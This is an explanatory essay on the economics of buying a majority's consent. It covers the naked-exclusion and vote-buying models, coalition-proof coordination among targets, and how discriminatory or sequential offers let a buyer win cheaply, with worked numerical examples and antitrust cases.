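# How coordination among targets limits the cheap buying of majorities

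## How a majority can be bought for almost nothing, and what it means for its members to coordinate

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies which agreements people accept and on what terms. One of its results concerns an outside party (the buyer) that needs the consent of some share of a group (the targets), such as a monopoly's customers or a legislature's members. Under certain conditions, the buyer can get that consent for almost nothing, even though the deal leaves every target worse off. The targets understand the harm, but each expects the deal to go through with or without its consent, so by refusing it would give up a small payment and prevent nothing.

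The result assumes that the targets decide separately. If they could agree beforehand to refuse, they would all do better, and the buyer would have to pay a substantial amount or give up. Economists disagree about how much the possibility of coordination protects a group. Some hold that coordination makes a majority expensive, while others have built models in which the buyer still wins by paying somewhat more or arranging its offers differently. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what "coordinating" allows the targets to do and what a target loses by agreeing to a deal that then falls through.

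### Exclusive contracts and cheap bribes

The idea came from a dispute over antitrust law. American courts had condemned several firms for making others promise not to deal with a rival. Alcoa, for example, had electrical companies promise not to supply competing aluminum makers. In 1956 Aaron Director and Edward Levi objected that such promises could not profitably keep rivals out, and Richard Posner and Robert Bork later took up the argument. A monopoly price costs customers more than it brings the seller, because customers also lose the benefit of purchases they no longer make, and the seller gains nothing from those. A seller that had to compensate its customers for the loss of competition would therefore pay them more than it gained.

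Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, accepted the arithmetic but denied that the seller has to pay full compensation. In their example, a seller has 100 customers, and a rival must serve at least 15 of them to produce at the lowest cost. Once 86 have signed exclusive contracts, only 14 are left and the rival stays away. A customer who believes the others will sign expects to face the monopoly price either way, and so gives up nothing by signing too.

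Three years later, *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer 1994) applied the argument to legislatures, where the puzzle is why votes sell so cheaply. In the 1790s, for instance, several Georgia legislators sold 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, far below its market value, in return for bribes of about $1,000 each. All but two of those involved lost their seats at the next election. The model also applies without a formal vote. By its account, a dictator whom every general dislikes can stay in power cheaply as long as the generals cannot easily communicate and each expects the others to stay loyal.

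### One buyer, three targets

The basic model has one buyer and N targets. The buyer succeeds if the number of targets who agree reaches a threshold K. If the buyer succeeds, it gains g for each target, and each target loses L.

In a simple example, a buyer faces three targets, A, B and C, with a threshold of two. Each target loses $14 if the buyer succeeds, and the buyer gains $10 per target, or $30 in all. (The $14 and $10 figures come from a larger example in Rasmusen and colleagues' paper, with 100 customers and a threshold of 90.) The targets together lose $42, so the deal destroys $12 of value. A single owner of all three positions would reject any price the buyer could afford.

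The buyer makes its offers, and the targets then answer simultaneously, without knowing each other's choices. Suppose the offer is an exclusive contract. In the payoffs that Segal (1999) gives for such a contract in *Contracting with Externalities*, a customer who signs loses the benefit of competition whether or not the rival enters, because the contract forbids it to buy from the rival. A customer who refuses keeps that benefit if the rival enters and loses it if the rival stays out. The first two rows of the table show one target's payoffs, where p is the payment it receives and zero is its position if the buyer had never appeared. The last two rows describe a vote, which works differently.

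| One target's choice | Neither of the others agrees | One of the others agrees | Both others agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract: sign | p − 14 | p − 14 | p − 14 |
| Contract: refuse | 0 | 0 | −14 |
| Vote: yes | p | p − 14 | p − 14 |
| Vote: no | 0 | 0 | −14 |

Suppose the buyer offers each target a penny to sign the contract. Economists predict behavior here with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. There are two such equilibria in which no target randomizes its choice. If all three sign, each ends up at −$13.99. A target that switched to refusing would get −$14, since the other two signatures are enough for the buyer, so nobody switches. If all three refuse, each stays at zero, and a target that signed alone would fall to −$13.99, so again nobody switches. Every target prefers the second equilibrium, but the first is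 just as stable when only one target considers switching.

Exactly two signatures cannot be an equilibrium at this price. Each signer would be pivotal, meaning that its own answer decides whether the buyer succeeds, and would save $13.99 by refusing. When all three sign, no one is pivotal because the buyer needs only two signatures, so a penny is enough reason for each to sign.

The other ingredient is an externality, an effect of one target's answer on the payoffs of the others. When A and B sign, they reduce C's payoff to −$14 even if C doesn't sign. Segal shows that the buyer's profit equals the total value of the deal to everyone minus what the targets would have if they refused, so the buyer gains from anything that makes refusing worse. In the example, the deal is worth −$12 in total. Each of the three targets would have −$14 as a lone refuser, which adds up to −$42. The buyer's profit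 is the difference, $30, which is its whole gain because it pays the targets nothing. Segal finds the same structure outside antitrust law, for example in corporate takeovers, where a raider who will loot the firm benefits from each shareholder's fear of holding shares after the others have sold.

### Which of the two equilibria?

Because the buyer moves first, the natural solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The targets' answers must form a Nash equilibrium after every offer the buyer might make, including offers it never makes, and the buyer chooses its offer knowing how the targets would respond. This rules out empty threats but does not settle the price, because at least two patterns are subgame-perfect. In one, the targets would all sign for a penny, so the buyer offers a penny. In the other, they would turn down anything less than $14, but the buyer can still offer slightly more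 than $14 to A and to B and nothing to C, which costs about $28 and leaves it about $2.

Rasmusen and colleagues went further in 1991. They argued that if the buyer can afford to compensate as many targets as it needs, the only equilibrium is for everyone to sign for nothing, because each target knows that the buyer could force the result if it had to. This doesn't follow. A target offered a penny is choosing among the payoffs that the penny offer creates, and if the other two are going to refuse, refusing is still best. The buyer's ability to offer more caps its cost at about $28 but doesn't reduce it to zero. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later reworked the analysis, and Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, thanked them for improving it. The reply keeps the conclusions that buying exclusion normally costs too much to be worthwhile and that, under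 limited conditions, it can be profitable and wasteful.

The payment a target requires depends on how likely it thinks the others are to sign. A target that signs gets p − 14 for certain, while one that refuses loses $14 only if both others sign. Signing is therefore the better choice when p is at least 14 times the probability that the others do *not* both sign. A target would accept a penny only if it were more than 99.9 percent sure that both others would sign. At 99 percent it would want 14 cents, and at even odds it would want $7. The cheap equilibrium exists for any positive payment, but with an exclusive contract, a tiny payment is enough only if each target is almost certain that both others will sign.

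Rasmusen and colleagues give reasons why customers might still expect the offer to succeed. Existing customers may see staying with their present seller as the obvious choice. A seller gains nothing by proposing contracts it expects to fail, so customers may infer from the proposal that it will work. The seller also often controls the procedure and can make offers that expire before customers have had time to consult each other. These are plausible explanations of equilibrium selection, but the model itself doesn't imply any of them.

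### What a "yes" costs when the buyer fails

In the last two rows of the table, the targets vote on a proposal. Someone who votes yes on a proposal that fails loses nothing and keeps the payment. Everything else is the same as before, but this change matters a good deal.

Unanimous refusal is no longer an equilibrium at any positive price. If B and C are voting no, A can vote yes and collect the penny without causing the proposal to pass. The buyer can still fail, but only with one yes and two noes. The target that votes yes gets the penny, and the other two refuse because a second yes would pass the proposal. In general, the buyer fails with exactly K − 1 targets agreeing, so each target that refuses knows its vote is pivotal.

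Votes and exclusive contracts also differ in what a target must believe before it accepts. A yes vote changes the outcome only if exactly K − 1 others say yes, so a voter does better to take the money when p is at least L times the probability of that event. In an exclusive contract, p must be at least L times the probability that fewer than K others sign. The two conditions can look similar in a group of three, but they diverge as the group grows. Suppose there are 101 targets and a threshold of 51, L is still $14, and each target treats every other target's answer as a coin toss. The chance that exactly 50 of the other 100 agree is about 8 percent, so a voter will say yes for about $1.11. The chance that fewer than 51 of them agree is about 54 percent, so a customer offered an exclusive contract will not sign for less than about $7.56. Voters in a large body will therefore sell cheaply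 even when they have no idea how the vote will go, while customers will do so only when they are fairly confident that the seller will get enough signatures.

Many real situations lie in between, and Rasmusen and Ramseyer offer a way to place them. They divide a legislator's costs into the cost of having voted yes on a bill that fails, the cost of having voted yes on a bill that passes, and the cost of belonging to a legislature that passed it, which also falls on those who voted no. In the exclusive-contract example the first cost is 14, the second is zero and the third is 14. In the pure vote the first is zero too. In both cases the price can't fall below the second cost. If constituents can see how their own representative voted and punish a yes on a bill that passed, no legislator will vote yes for a penny, however certain the result. Rasmusen and Ramseyer therefore predict larger bribes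 where voters are better informed. The price can be near zero only if agreeing adds nothing to a target's loss once the deal goes through.

The main illustration is an intermediate case in which five legislators vote on a statute that needs three votes. A legislator who votes yes while the others vote no loses 5. If the statute passes, each legislator loses 10, regardless of how they voted. An autocrat who bore the total loss of 50 alone would refuse any bribe below 50. The five legislators may pass the statute for a trivial sum if each expects the others to vote for it.

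### From no coordination to binding pacts

At one end, the targets do not coordinate at all. Each takes the others' answers as given and decides only its own. Nash equilibrium assumes this, and under that assumption "all sign for a penny" is stable.

The next possibility is that the targets can talk but cannot make binding commitments. Rasmusen and colleagues thought that talk alone would usually defeat the scheme, writing that "exclusion is unlikely if customers can communicate easily." *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) provides a definition of what such talk can achieve, which is needed to check this claim. Without binding commitments, an agreement matters only if it is self-enforcing. A Nash equilibrium may fail this test because some group of players may be able to agree on a joint change that benefits all of them. But that change is also only an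 agreement, so it counts only if it too would be self-enforcing.

This makes the definition recursive, as Moreno and Wooders (1996) spell out in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*. Any change that one player makes alone counts as self-enforcing, since there is nobody to betray. A joint change by two players is self-enforcing if neither would then gain by a further change alone. A joint change by three is self-enforcing if no single member or pair among them has a further change that is both profitable and self-enforcing. The definition extends in the same way to groups of any size. A set of choices is a coalition-proof equilibrium if no group, including the group of all players, has a self-enforcing change that makes every member better off.

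Suppose all three targets are about to sign the penny contracts, but B and C talk and agree to refuse. Only A's signature remains, so the buyer fails, and B and C each move from −$13.99 to zero. Neither would then go back on the plan, because if B or C signed, it would receive a penny and lose $14. The joint refusal is therefore self-enforcing, so "all sign for a penny" is not coalition-proof. The outcome in which all three refuse is coalition-proof, because no target can end up above zero at a price of a penny.

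A didn't have to take part in that conversation, because any group of N − K + 1 targets can deny the buyer its threshold. That group is two targets in the example of three and 15 in the example of 100 customers. The same pair can defeat a penny vote. If B and C vote no while A takes the penny, neither of them wants to switch, since a second yes would pass the proposal. The near-zero price therefore fails in both payoff cases when targets can talk to each other, as long as the buyer simply offers a small sum for a yes.

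Robert Aumann had proposed a more demanding notion, the strong equilibrium, in 1959. A strong equilibrium has to resist every joint change that would benefit the group making it, whether or not the members would afterwards keep to the change. Moreno and Wooders use a prisoner's dilemma to explain why this is too demanding. Two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect; a player who defects on a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. The only equilibrium is for both to defect. It isn't a strong one, because both would gain by switching to cooperation together, so the game has no strong equilibrium. But neither player would keep to the switch, since each could then gain by defecting. A promise that both players would break seems a poor reason to reject an equilibrium, and mutual defection does qualify as coalition-proof.

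Moreno and Wooders also show that a game may have no coalition-proof equilibrium in Bernheim and colleagues' sense. In their three-player coin-matching game, two of the players can break every Nash equilibrium by a joint change that they would keep to. Under the penny contracts, however, universal refusal is both a strong and a coalition-proof equilibrium.

Finally the targets may be able to make a binding pact, one that somebody outside the group enforces, for example by fining whoever sells. A pact like this changes the payoffs themselves, so the targets no longer have to find an agreement that each would keep voluntarily. Rasmusen and Ramseyer separate it sharply from talk. Legislators who can negotiate with one another, they write, will get bribes that equal their costs. Only legislators who can *enforce* their agreements will come close to collecting the full value of what they sell.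 (Failing that, the legislators may prefer to ban bribery altogether.)

If a pact binds the three targets, A, B and C, to act as one, they will demand at least the $42 that the deal would cost them. The buyer stands to gain only $30, so it will give up. If the targets can talk but can't bind themselves, the buyer can still get the deal through.

### The price of certainty

A cautious buyer will not want to rely on the targets' expectations, so it can look for offers that succeed even in the equilibrium that is worst for it. The guaranteed price is the threshold total for such offers. With any smaller total, the buyer fails in some equilibrium, and with slightly more, it can succeed in all of them. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined what changes when the buyer cannot steer the targets to the equilibrium it prefers. Halac (2024), in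 *Contracting for Coordination*, presents the general reasoning and lists exclusive dealing among its applications.

Halac's smallest example has two agents. Each loses 1 if both agree and 2 if it agrees alone. Paying each agent 1 makes joint agreement an equilibrium, but joint refusal is still one too, because an agent that agreed alone would lose 1 overall. To remove the second equilibrium, the buyer must pay one agent 2, which makes agreeing worthwhile whatever the other does. The other agent can then count on the first to agree and needs only 1. Guaranteeing agreement therefore costs 3, compared with 2 if the buyer trusts the agents to coordinate in its favor. The method pays identical agents unequally because the buyer ranks them and pays each just enough to agree if only those ahead of it agree.

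Under the ranking, the buyer offers $14 to A, $14 to B and nothing to C. A has to be willing to sign even if nobody else does, which takes $14. B has to be willing to sign when only A does. One signature is below the threshold, so B could still stop the deal by refusing and also needs $14. C will lose $14 whether or not it signs, because A and B have already provided enough signatures, so the buyer doesn't have to pay for its consent. The total is $28. If the buyer had to make a uniform offer, the same amount to every target, being certain of a majority would cost $42, and the buyer would not pay it. The $28 total is possible only with discriminatory offers, which pay some targets and not others.

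The $28 offer also works when the targets talk to each other. A and B each get a few cents over $14, which leaves them slightly better off than if the buyer had never come. They can't do better by refusing together, since a target that refuses never gets more than zero. C can plead with them but has nothing to offer in return. The buyer keeps a little under $2, and C loses $14 without compensation.

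Every coalition-proof equilibrium, as Bernheim and colleagues define it, is also a Nash equilibrium, so offers that succeed in all Nash equilibria also succeed in all coalition-proof ones. Non-binding talk can therefore raise the buyer's bill up to the guaranteed price, but no further. In the example, it raises the bill from a few cents to the full guaranteed price of $28. In other settings, the guaranteed price depends heavily on the payoffs and on the offers open to the buyer. For committee votes, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, find that the cheapest way to guarantee passage is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority.

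### When talk cannot help

A and B sign at $14 and a few cents because signing is then a dominant strategy, the better choice whatever the others do. The targets can agree to refuse, but even a target that believes the others' assurances still does better by signing. Assurances help only where a target would have signed because it feared the others would.

In the contract example this does limited damage, because a payment large enough to make signing dominant also covers the recipient's whole loss. Rasmusen and Ramseyer describe a worse possibility. Suppose the lobbyist offers each of their five legislators 6. If the statute is going to fail anyway, a legislator gets 6 − 5 = 1 by voting yes and 0 by voting no. If it is going to pass anyway, a legislator gets 6 − 10 = −4 by voting yes and −10 by voting no. Voting yes is better in both cases, so all five do it and end up with −4 each, when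 they could have had 0. Rasmusen and Ramseyer liken this to a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that an agreement to refuse would break down, since any one legislator would still want to take the bribe.

Their table of payoffs has only those two columns, though, so it omits the case where a legislator is pivotal. If exactly two of the other four vote yes, a third yes vote passes the statute and gives the legislator a payoff of −4, while a no vote defeats it and gives a payoff of 0. A bribe of 6 therefore doesn't make voting yes dominant. Three legislators who agree to vote no can rely on one another, because each knows that switching to yes would pass the statute. Talk works here for the same reason it worked for B and C.

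To make it fail, the buyer has to deal with the pivotal case, which it can do by promising a large sum to any target whose vote is decisive. Dal Bó (2007) shows in *Bribing Voters* that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently can control a committee at no cost. In the three-target vote, a promise of $15 for a decisive yes and a penny for any other yes makes yes the better answer in every column of the table. All three vote yes, so nobody is decisive and the buyer pays three cents. The targets would all gain by refusing together, so the outcome is not a strong equilibrium. It is still coalition-proof, because each target would break the agreement to refuse.

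## The case that coordination makes a majority expensive

Segal and Whinston made the fullest case for this view in 2000, in a comment on the original paper about exclusive contracts. As in that paper, one buyer offers exclusive contracts to N identical targets. They assumed that the buyer makes all its offers at once and in public. They compared targets that decide separately with targets that can coordinate on any joint refusal they would all keep to, which is the coalition-proof standard. They also compared a buyer that must offer every target the same payment with one that can vary the payment by target. Coordination is a complete defense against a buyer that must offer equal payments, but only a partial defense against one that can vary them.

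This example has 100 targets. If the buyer succeeds, it gains $10 per target ($1,000 in total), and each target loses $14 ($1,400 in total).

### The same payment for everyone

Segal and Whinston's Proposition 1 covers uniform offers to targets that decide separately. The buyer can succeed or fail in equilibrium, and if it succeeds, it may pay anything from zero to $10 per target. Above $10, it would lose money on the deal. The price can exceed zero because expectations about it are self-fulfilling. If each target believes the others will refuse anything below $6, each will refuse it too, and the buyer does best to offer $6. Rasmusen and colleagues had already described beliefs of this kind in 1991.

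Failure is always possible here because a uniform offer that guaranteed success would cost the buyer $1,400, which is more than the whole gain. The same is true of any deal that costs the targets more than it brings the buyer.

In Proposition 2, the offer is still uniform but the targets can coordinate, and the buyer never succeeds. The proof extends the argument about penny contracts to every price the buyer can afford. The buyer won't offer more than $10, so a target that signs always ends up losing at least $4. The best payoff any target can get is therefore still zero, and they all get it if they all refuse. No target or group of targets can do better by signing after all, so the agreement to refuse is self-enforcing, and every target prefers it to any outcome in which the buyer succeeds.

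This argument does not depend on the threshold. A buyer that needed only 10 signatures out of 100 would fail just as surely as one that needed 90. In practice the two cases would probably be quite different, because 91 targets must refuse for the first buyer to fail, but only 11 for the second.

The vote turns out the same way as it did when the payment was a penny. Targets that agree to block the proposal will keep to the agreement, because any uniform payment the buyer can afford is smaller than the loss if the proposal passes.

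How reassuring this is depends on how much the targets trust one another. Coalition-proofness assumes that once they have agreed to refuse, each is sure that the others will. Suppose instead that a target has doubts, and the buyer offers nearly its whole gain, $10 each. Signing costs the target $4 for certain, while refusing costs it $14 if enough of the others sign. It does better to refuse only if it is more than about 71 percent confident that the buyer will fail. An agreement that would easily survive an offer of a penny could therefore fail at $10. But the buyer would be left with almost no profit, so even this more fragile coordination makes consent expensive.

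### Paying some targets and not others

In Proposition 3, the buyer can make discriminatory offers. As in the three-target example, it can succeed by compensating just enough targets in full and paying the rest nothing.

*Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers* (Chen and Zápal, 2022) shows why the deal requires full compensation for enough targets to reach the threshold. If too few are fully compensated, the others can defeat the deal by refusing together, and they do. Partial compensation is therefore wasted. An offer of $13 achieves no more than an offer of zero, because a coordinated target that could still help stop the deal will refuse both.

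The cheapest way to succeed is to pay exactly K targets their full loss L and the rest nothing, for a total of K × L. The buyer earns N × g if it succeeds, so it goes ahead only if N × g is at least K × L. Dividing both sides by N × L shows that the share of targets it needs, K/N, can be no larger than g/L. With a gain of $10 and a loss of $14 per target, the buyer goes ahead only if it needs no more than about 71 percent of the targets.

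| Signatures needed out of 100 | Price with coordinated targets | Buyer's profit if it paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | $714 | $286 | Buyer succeeds |
| 71 | $994 | $6 | Buyer succeeds |
| 72 | $1,008 | −$8 | Buyer gives up |
| 86 | $1,204 | −$204 | Buyer gives up |
| 94 | $1,316 | −$316 | Buyer gives up |

When the targets coordinate, a simple majority that might have cost a few cents costs $714. Up to 71 signatures, coordination affects only the price. A buyer that can discriminate will still succeed, because it can always fall back on fully compensating K of the targets. From 72 signatures on, the buyer can't afford that fallback and depends entirely on the targets' failure to organize, so coordination stops the deal.

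The row for 86 signatures matches the opening example in the 1991 paper, where the rival needed at least 15 of the 100 customers. At these gains and losses, coordinated customers would have been safe. They become vulnerable when the rival needs 30 or more customers, because 71 or fewer signatures then keep it out. A rival that can survive on a small share of the market is much harder to exclude, even though it looks like the weaker competitor.

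The 71 percent comes from an invented example, but a textbook market gives a similar figure. With a straight-line demand curve and constant costs, a monopolist's profit is exactly two-thirds of what its customers lose compared with a competitive price. The dividing line would then be about 67 percent, and the monopolist could still profitably buy a simple majority. A simple majority rule protects coordinated targets only against buyers that gain less than about half of what the targets lose. A three-quarters rule would stop any buyer that gains less than three-quarters of that loss. If the buyer needs unanimous consent, it can't profit from any deal in which the targets lose more than it gains.

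Coordination stops a buyer from getting a majority for almost nothing, but even in the strongest version of the case for it, a buyer with enough to gain can pay some of the targets to impose the loss on the rest. With a threshold of 51, the 51 paid targets break even and the other 49 lose $686 between them. Coordination moves $714 from the buyer to the paid targets, but the deal still destroys $400 of value, exactly as much as when everyone signed for a penny.

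The buyer needs all 51 signatures it has paid for, and each of those signers is only a few cents better off than if the buyer had never come. The other 49 targets could seemingly block the purchase by offering one signer a dollar to refuse, which would save them $686. Segal and Whinston's result excludes this because their targets can talk but can't pay each other. A promise of a dollar for refusing is worth something only if someone will enforce it, which makes it a form of binding pact. The buyer could also respond by compensating a few spare targets, so a dollar might not be enough to stop it.

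### Would a ban on unequal offers be enough?

Innes and Sexton (1994), in *Strategic Buyers and Exclusionary Contracts*, had drawn a similar distinction between uniform and discriminatory offers by a different argument. In their model, customers can respond to the incumbent seller's proposal, contract with the outside rival or produce for themselves. Exclusive contracts are then generally efficient and keep out only rivals whose entry would have been wasteful. But when there are several unorganized customers, the seller divides and conquers by treating some better than others, and sometimes deters a rival that should have entered. Innes and Sexton propose prohibiting price discrimination while leaving the parties free to sign any exclusive agreement they like.

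That remedy works in Proposition 2, where a buyer restricted to uniform offers fails against coordinated targets, but it depends on the targets being alike. Chen and Zápal let them differ in size, so that a large customer has more to lose from monopoly and also brings the seller more profit. Suppose three customers have sizes 1, 1 and 3, the seller gains $10 and the customers lose $14 per unit of size, and the seller must sign up customers with a combined size of 2. It offers each customer $14. This fully compensates the two small customers, who sign, and their signatures are enough. The large customer loses $42 and gets $14. The seller spends $42 and gains $50, so a uniform offer succeeds even though the customers can coordinate.

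The offer is uniform only in that each customer gets the same sum. A seller that had to pay the same amount per unit of size would need to spend $70 to gain $50, and Proposition 2 would hold again. A rule against discrimination therefore has to specify what must be equal.

A large customer may also have a veto. If the seller in this example needed a combined size of 3, it couldn't succeed without the largest customer, and Chen and Zápal show that no uniform offer can then be profitable. With discriminatory offers, the seller can pay that customer $42, pay the two small ones nothing, and keep $8. The largest customer gets its full compensation because it can block the deal.

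The rule has another weakness if a target can commit part of what it has. *Market-Share Contracts, Exclusive Dealing, and the Integer Problem* (Chen and Shaffer, 2018) studies contracts in which a customer promises to buy some minimum share of its purchases from the seller and can buy the rest elsewhere. Customers can coordinate, as in Segal and Whinston's work, but nobody knows in advance how many signatures will deter the rival, and each signature only makes entry less likely. Chen and Shaffer report from their earlier work that, in such a setting, a seller that must make everyone the same offer can never profit from full exclusivity but can profit from partial commitments.

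As a rough calculation, suppose the chance that the rival stays out equals the share of the market that customers have committed, and the seller asks each of the 100 customers to commit 30 percent of its purchases. A signer loses 30 percent of $14, or $4.20, on the committed part. Its own signature hardly affects the rival, so a payment of about $4.23 is enough to make signing the better choice whatever the others do. If all 100 sign, there is a 30 percent chance that the rival stays out, and each customer loses a further $2.94 on average on the purchases it kept free. The seller expects to earn $5.10 per customer, $3 from the committed part and $2.10 from the rest, and pays each customer $4.23.

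The customers would all be better off if they all refused, and they can tell each other so, but each would still sign. The payment that makes signing dominant covers only the loss on the committed part of a customer's purchases, whereas under full exclusivity it would cover the whole loss. The seller can therefore treat all the customers alike and still leave each one uncompensated for the loss on its uncommitted purchases.

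In all of these models except Innes and Sexton's, the rival stands by while the buyer signs up its targets. Coordination might do better if the rival could bid too, as it can in Karlinger and Motta's *Exclusionary Pricing When Scale Matters*. The product in their model is worthless unless enough people use it, as with an operating system. The incumbent already has enough users and the rival does not, but the rival has lower costs, and both announce their prices at the same time. There are always equilibria in which everyone stays with the incumbent, even at a higher price, because nobody wants to be alone on the new product. None of these equilibria is coalition-proof. If both firms must charge uniform prices, there is also always an equilibrium in which the more efficient rival wins.

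A rival has a much harder time winning when the incumbent can charge customers different prices. Suppose there are two equally large customers, the rival needs both, the product is worth $1 to each, and the incumbent's cost is 60 cents a unit. The incumbent can charge one customer 20 cents and the other $1 and still break even. It can offer the low price to either customer, so the rival has to offer 20 cents to both. A rival with costs of 50 cents a unit would win under uniform prices but can't afford to do this. So even when the rival can bid, the incumbent still benefits from paying one target at the expense of another.

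### How often do the conditions hold?

Rasmusen and colleagues, replying to Segal and Whinston in 2000, stressed that exclusion is profitable only under several conditions. There must be a minimum scale below which firms can't operate efficiently, and customers must expect the scheme to succeed and be unable to coordinate against it. Segal and Whinston's result shows that the last two conditions are not always necessary. At a threshold of 51, a buyer that pays $714 succeeds even against customers who coordinate and have no particular expectations. Inability to coordinate is necessary for *cheap* exclusion, and for any exclusion above the 71 percent line.

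Rasmusen and colleagues are more persuasive when they doubt that the theory fits real cases. In a longer version of their reply, they reviewed the Supreme Court decisions that shaped American law on exclusive dealing and found that none of the three main ones fits. In *Tampa Electric*, a coal supplier had tied up about 1 percent of the coal market in the southeastern United States. In *Standard Stations*, an oil company with exclusive contracts sold less than a quarter of the gasoline in the West, and more than 75 competitors remained. In *Jefferson Parish*, a hospital in the New Orleans area used a single group of anesthesiologists, but the area had at least 20 hospitals. None of these firms could have hoped to reach the threshold, whether each signature cost a penny or full price. The leading cases are therefore poor evidence for naked exclusion, though they don't show that it never happens.

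*Lorain Journal* comes closer. A newspaper in a small Ohio town refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station, which depended on local advertising and might have needed a large share of it to survive. Rasmusen and colleagues still had two reservations. Coordination should be easiest in a small town, where the advertisers might all belong to the same church and Lions Club, although there were at least 54 of them. The station was also already on the air. If it was going to stay there for a while, advertisers would lose something by giving it up even if they were certain it would eventually close, and the newspaper would have had to compensate them. Exclusion might still have been profitable, but it would have cost the newspaper something even if the advertisers had never spoken to each other.

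## The case that ordered or conditional offers keep the price low

In Segal and Whinston's model, coordination among targets makes a majority expensive if the buyer must make all its offers at once and can base each target's payment only on that target's own answer. Segal and Whinston also found that a buyer that approaches the targets one after another can again get their consent for almost nothing, even if no target is confused, pessimistic or out of touch with the others. Dal Bó found that the price is also almost nothing when the payment to one target can depend on the other targets' answers.

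### One signature at a time

In the earlier example of A, B and C, two signatures on exclusive contracts cost $28 if the buyer gets them at the same time and with certainty. The buyer could instead approach A, then B, then C, with each target knowing how the earlier ones answered. Economists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last decisions first and reasoning back to the beginning.

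Suppose A refuses. The buyer then needs both B and C. Either could stop the deal, so each demands $14, and the buyer pays because $28 is less than the $30 it stands to gain. The rival is kept out anyway, so A would have done better to sign for a penny. Once A has signed, the buyer needs only one more signature. If B refuses, C can hold out for $14, and the buyer will pay it because keeping the rival out is still worth $20 on the two customers who haven't signed. B therefore also signs for a penny. The buyer doesn't need C's signature and pays two cents in total.

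The buyer still needs to be able to pay the $28. A accepts because it knows the buyer would spend that money if A refused.

An agreement among the three to refuse doesn't help them. After A refuses as agreed, the buyer offers B and then C a few cents more than $14. Each does slightly better by accepting than if the buyer had never made any offers. A can foresee this, so it has little reason to rely on B's and C's assurances.

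### When the buyer can't afford to pay everyone

Segal and Whinston's Proposition 4 covers buyers that, unlike the one in that example, could not have compensated a majority in full. One is the buyer that needed 94 of 100 signatures and gave up because they would have cost $1,316 with the targets coordinating. If it can approach the targets in order, once each, it gets all 94 for pennies.

The reason is that the buyer can't get early payments back, so they don't affect whether it continues. Suppose six targets have already refused, and the buyer needs every one that remains. Each of these can stop the deal and wants $14. Whether the buyer will pay depends on how many signatures it already holds. With 79, it needs 15 more, at a cost of $210. The 21 customers who haven't signed are worth $210 to it if the rival stays out, so it is just worth finishing. The buyer earns its $10 on each of the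 79 under contract either way. With 78 signatures, it would have to spend $224 to gain $220, so it would stop.

Now suppose only five targets have refused, so the buyer can absorb one more refusal. Once it holds 79 signatures, a refusal no longer stops the deal, because the buyer would go on and pay the others in full. From then on, targets sign for a penny. Those approached earlier are still pivotal and want $14. A buyer with 27 signatures would go on, because another 52 at full price would cost $728 and it would gain $730 on the 73 customers not yet signed. With 26 signatures, it would not go on.

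The same step can be repeated. If targets sign for free once n others have signed, then with one more refusal to spare they do so once n′ have signed, where

n′ = (L × n − N × g) / (L − g), rounded up.

Starting from 94, the formula gives 79, then 27, then a negative number. The table shows what this means for a buyer that has no signatures yet.

| Refusals the buyer can still absorb | Signatures it must buy at $14 before the rest are free | Cost of those signatures | Result |
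|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | $1,316 | Buyer gives up |
| 1 | 79 | $1,106 | Buyer gives up |
| 2 | 27 | $378 | Buyer succeeds |
| 3 or more | 0 | – | Buyer succeeds for pennies |

The buyer begins with six refusals to spare, so it is in the last row from the start.

The targets could stop the buyer if the first five all refused, because it would then be left in the second row and would give up. But if the first four refused, the fifth target's refusal would be decisive, so the buyer would offer it a little over $14, and it would accept. The fourth target can foresee that if it refuses, the buyer will pay 27 of the others in full and succeed anyway, so it signs for a penny. The three before it have even less reason to hold out.

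With these gains and losses, the buyer pays pennies for any threshold up to 97 signatures out of 100 and gives up at 98, so the price does not rise gradually with the threshold.

Segal and Whinston's Corollary 2 extends the result to large groups. The numbers in the sequence, 94, 79 and 27, are 6, 21 and 73 short of the 100 needed for unanimity. Apart from rounding, each step multiplies this distance by L/(L − g), which is 3.5 here. A group of 1,000 with the same 94 percent rule would need the same three steps, but the buyer could succeed despite 60 refusals. So if the required share is fixed below 100 percent and there are enough targets, each small relative to the whole, the purchase is always free.

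This holds even for a buyer with very little to gain. Suppose it earns only $1 per target, each target still loses $14, and it needs 51 signatures out of 100. The distance from unanimity now grows by less than 8 percent at each step, and it takes 11 steps to get below zero. The buyer has 49 refusals to spare. It therefore pays about 51 cents for a deal that earns it $100 and costs the targets $1,400. If the buyer had made all its offers at once to coordinated targets, it could have afforded only seven signatures.

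This last example is hard to believe as a forecast. The first target must reason through 11 steps about what later targets and the buyer would do after refusals that never happen, and must trust everyone else to do the same. The three-target version requires much less reasoning and trust.

### Promises and money already spent

Proposition 4 depends heavily on the sunk payments, and a model of voting shows how much. In *Sequential Vote Buying*, Chen and Zápal (2021) study a leader who approaches committee members one at a time and makes each a final offer for a vote. They compare payments made on the spot with promises payable only if the proposal passes. The members may differ in how much they would lose.

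With promises, the proposal passes if the leader's gain is larger than the sum of the K smallest losses, and otherwise it fails. Passing it costs the leader almost nothing if the members are patient and the rule is short of unanimity. A member who refuses only delays the proposal while the leader goes to somebody else, so a small payment for the lost time is enough. If 100 members each lose $14 and the leader gains $1,000, the proposal passes if it needs 71 votes or fewer. A buyer that makes all its offers at once wins in the same cases, but has to spend much more.

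Chen and Zápal confirm this by solving a version in which the leader must make all its promises simultaneously. The condition for passing stays the same, but the leader now pays K members their full losses. It can't threaten any member because it can't respond to a refusal by making someone else a better offer.

Paying on the spot lets the leader win even when it needs more than 71 percent of the votes. Suppose it needs 94 votes. If it only promises to pay on success, it fails, because every vote bought at $14 adds to what it will then owe. If it pays on the spot and has already bought 23 votes, it needs at most $994 for the other 71, and will spend that to gain $1,000. By the same reasoning as before, the votes are then nearly free from the start. The leader does better by risking its money because the money already spent makes its threat to continue believable.

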